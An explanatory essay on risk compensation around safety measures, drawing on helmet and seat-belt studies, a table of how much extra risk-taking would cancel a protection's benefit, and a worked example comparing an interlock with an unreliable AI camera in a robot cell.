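A technician who knows that a robot arm will stop for her may reach in sooner or stop watching it. This is called risk compensation, and critics of safety devices sometimes argue that it cancels the devices' benefit. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) found some support for risk compensation. Eighty people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and were told that the tracker was being tested. They then inflated a virtual balloon that earned more with each pump but could burst. Those in helmets scored about 30% higher on the measure of risk-taking, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's *d* of about 0.6).

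A helmet can't protect anyone from a virtual balloon, so these people were not responding to a real reduction in danger. Most other studies have not found the effect. In *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019), Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it.

People may take more risks in response to a safety measure if they notice it being added. In *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation* (1988), Streff and Geller had people drive a go-kart with or without a seat belt. Drivers who wore a belt from the start did not drive faster than those without one. But people who began without a belt and then put one on increased their speed more than people who wore one throughout. An operator who worked in a robot cell before it had sensors may therefore change her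 behaviour more than a newcomer who has always worked with them, although no one has tested this with robots.

The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. The table starts from 100 injuries and uses an assumed 30% increase in the risks people take after a plant adds a protection.

| Reduction in injuries if behaviour stays the same | Injuries after people take 30% more risks | Extra risk-taking needed to cancel the benefit |
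|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 | 25% |
| 50% | 65 | 100% |
| 90% | 13 | 900% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 9,900% |

Risk compensation could easily cancel the benefit of a weak protection, such as a warning sign, but it would have to be enormous to cancel the benefit of a good interlock. Suppose a technician checks that the arm has halted on 95% of her entries, so she enters without protection 5% of the time. The plant then fits an interlock that fails once in 5,000 openings, and she stops checking. She now enters without protection 0.02% of the time, though she would be safer still if she kept checking. If the plant instead fits an AI camera that fails to detect her on one entry in ten, and she stops checking, she will enter without protection 10% of the time, twice as often as before.
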